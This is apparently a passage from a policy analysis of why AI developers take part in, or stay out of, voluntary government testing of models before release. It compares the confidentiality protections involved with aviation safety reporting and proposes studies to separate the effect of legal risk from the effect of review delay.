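OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their testing agreements without a new FOIA exemption or immunity from lawsuits. OpenAI and Anthropic, the first to sign, kept working with CAISI after President Trump revoked Biden's reporting order in January 2025, which suggests that legal compulsion was not their only reason to cooperate.

The August 2026 framework gave developers no statutory protection either. But *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies at the White House briefing agreed to the arrangement. Semafor reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the day of the briefing, although Axios reported that three of them had commented on a draft.

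Agreeing to a framework is easier than handing over a model, so it is limited evidence that developers will share sensitive information despite weak protections. The 28 messages that the White House listed in the Protect Democracy lawsuit are stronger evidence. Officials say the names in them came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. Some developers were therefore sharing commercially sensitive information between June and September 2026 with no better protection than Exemption 4.

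These companies had other reasons to cooperate. In 2025 the Defense Department gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and Microsoft has sold software to the government for decades. A company that sells to the government doesn't want to be the one that refused a safety test. Cooperating can also give a company influence, as when industry representatives got the proposed review shortened.

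Developers probably also take part because they fear harsher government action. They know that Congress is considering mandatory testing, and since the June 2026 directive against Anthropic's models they have known that the Commerce Department can take a product off the market overnight. A developer may reasonably decide that an official who has already tested its model is less likely to panic about it. In terms of the formula, staying out has become riskier, so taking part is worth more, and that added value can outweigh a large legal risk.

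The leading developers' record therefore rules out only the strong claim that weak protection keeps all developers away. It can't show what they held back or how they would behave if the government had less power over them.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

Aviation has a much longer record of voluntary reporting. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

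The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program in 1975. Officials soon recognized that pilots would be reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names and other identifying details before anyone else sees a report, and returns the identifying part of the form to the pilot as proof of filing.

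Pilots also benefit directly from reporting. The FAA may not use the reports to punish them, except when the reports involve accidents or crimes. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and files a report within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, even if the FAA learns of the violation from another source. The program received about 400 reports a month at first and roughly 100,000 a year by the late 2010s, though some of that growth came from electronic filing and from airlines forwarding reports their employees had already written.

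Airlines have a separate protection under a 1996 law. The FAA must withhold safety information that companies volunteer if it finds that disclosure would discourage them from providing it and that the information helps the agency do its job. The information doesn't have to be commercial, so a similar law for CAISI would cover a biology-risk assessment.

Even aviation's protections have gaps. After a Comair jet crashed in Kentucky in 2006, a federal court refused to treat employees' safety reports as privileged, so the victims' families could demand them. Fear of employers can also stop people from reporting. American Airlines' reporting program for pilots lapsed in 2008 because the company and the pilots' union couldn't agree on how to protect pilots from discipline.

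The comparison with aviation suggests that who receives a report may matter as much as the secrecy rules. CAISI has no power to punish a developer, but it answers to the same secretary as the export-control office that restricted Anthropic's models. A system closer to aviation's would put the testers in a separate agency and bar regulators from using what developers tell the testers.

But an AI developer is in a different position from a pilot. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands of others, while a report on an unusually capable unreleased model could have come from only a handful of companies. NASA can also publish an anonymous account of a near miss so that other pilots learn from it, but publishing a hazard finding might help someone build a weapon. Banning the use of reports for enforcement is also riskier in AI, because officials may need to act on a single alarming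 result.

The aviation figures don't isolate the effect of legal protection either. Pilots got confidentiality, a neutral recipient and relief from penalties at almost the same time, so the growth in reports can't show which mattered most.

### Who is most likely to stay out?

#### Small developers

A small developer pays nearly as much as a large one for a lawyer to review a testing agreement, but has far less revenue to cover it. Just Security makes this point about collaboration between companies, and notes that the Frontier Model Forum has no startups among its members. A small developer may also have only one valuable secret, so a leak could ruin the company.

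A developer with little money has more to gain from free expert testing than a wealthy one, and is a less attractive target for a lawsuit. It is also much less likely to have a model powerful enough to interest the government.

Some small developers may be absent because nobody invited them. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. Semafor noted before the meeting that if the White House didn't publish the document, companies that hadn't been briefed would face a complicated choice about whether to opt in. Publishing it would help them more than a new FOIA exemption would, and CAISI could reduce their legal bills by offering a standard agreement.

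#### Foreign developers

American law protects foreign companies better than they might expect. Exemption 4 covers information from any "person", including a foreign company. CISA 2015 excludes foreign powers, such as companies that a foreign government controls, but it does not generally exclude private foreign companies. A private French developer's flaw report would therefore get much the same protection as an American developer's.

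For foreign developers, a lack of trust is probably a bigger obstacle than weak legal protections. A foreign developer may worry that officials will pass what they learn to American intelligence agencies or use it to justify trade restrictions, and no FOIA exemption prevents either. It also has less to gain, since it may not want American government contracts and may already answer to regulators at home. The developers with announced CAISI agreements are all American or American-owned.

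Chinese developers are the clearest example, since better confidentiality would be unlikely to persuade them to show their models to the National Security Agency. Nolan notes that Washington worries most about open-weight releases from companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. CAISI can test these companies' open models, as it did with DeepSeek's in 2025, but only after release, which is too late to warn defenders in advance.

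#### Open-weight developers

An open-weight developer has less to lose from disclosure because its weights will soon be public anyway, but it has more reason to worry about liability. For example, on day 20 of a 30-day review, officials might tell the developer in the five-item example that its model can help a novice make a pathogen. Because the developer can't withdraw the weights after release, it has to fix the model first, postpone the release or abandon it. If it publishes on schedule and someone uses the model in an attack, the victims' lawyers will seek the warning as evidence.

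A developer determined to publish a model might prefer not to know about hazards, and might be tempted to skip its own tests too. A more responsible developer would want to find hazards before release, especially if it couldn't fix them later. Confidentiality rules barely affect this choice. Protection from lawsuits might, but a law that shielded developers who ignored a warning would remove a good reason to heed it.

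For now, open-weight developers also get less from taking part, because the framework, as last reported, leaves their models out. Companies that work with open weights told Nolan they were unsure whether they could submit a model. Some fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". That fear could make them keen to join, so if they don't take part, legal risk may not be the reason.

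### Telling legal risk apart from delay

Delay could easily harm a developer more than the legal risks do. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in mid-2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to Just Security. A 30-day wait would take up a seventh to a quarter of that lead. The review may also interrupt a company's own work. Nolan takes reports about the framework to suggest that a developer's staff would have limited access to their own model while the government holds it. A better FOIA exemption would not reduce the delay or the interruption.

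If CISA 2015 lapses again on December 11, researchers could use the lapse to measure how legal protection affects reporting. They would compare how many reports the same companies send before and during the lapse. Reports of specific software flaws would lose the law's protection, so researchers would count them separately from general hazard findings, such as biology-risk assessments, which the law never protected. A government shutdown or the December holidays would probably reduce both kinds of report, so a larger fall in flaw reports would suggest that companies were reacting to the loss of protection. The researchers would need access to the records of GOLD EAGLE and CAISI, and enough reports for a meaningful comparison.

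A randomized trial would be more convincing. CAISI could offer each developer either its usual memorandum or a binding agreement with strict secrecy terms, and either a 10-day or a 30-day review. Choosing the agreement and the review period independently at random would separate the effect of legal protection from the effect of delay. The trial should also measure how many hazard findings each developer shared and in how much detail, because a developer can join without revealing much.

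The main difficulty is finding enough developers. The trial would need about 200 to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in participation from 40% to 60%, and only a handful build the most powerful models, so CAISI would have to recruit mostly small and open-weight developers. Their answers might not apply to OpenAI or Google, but the leading companies are already taking part, and least is known about why the others stay out.
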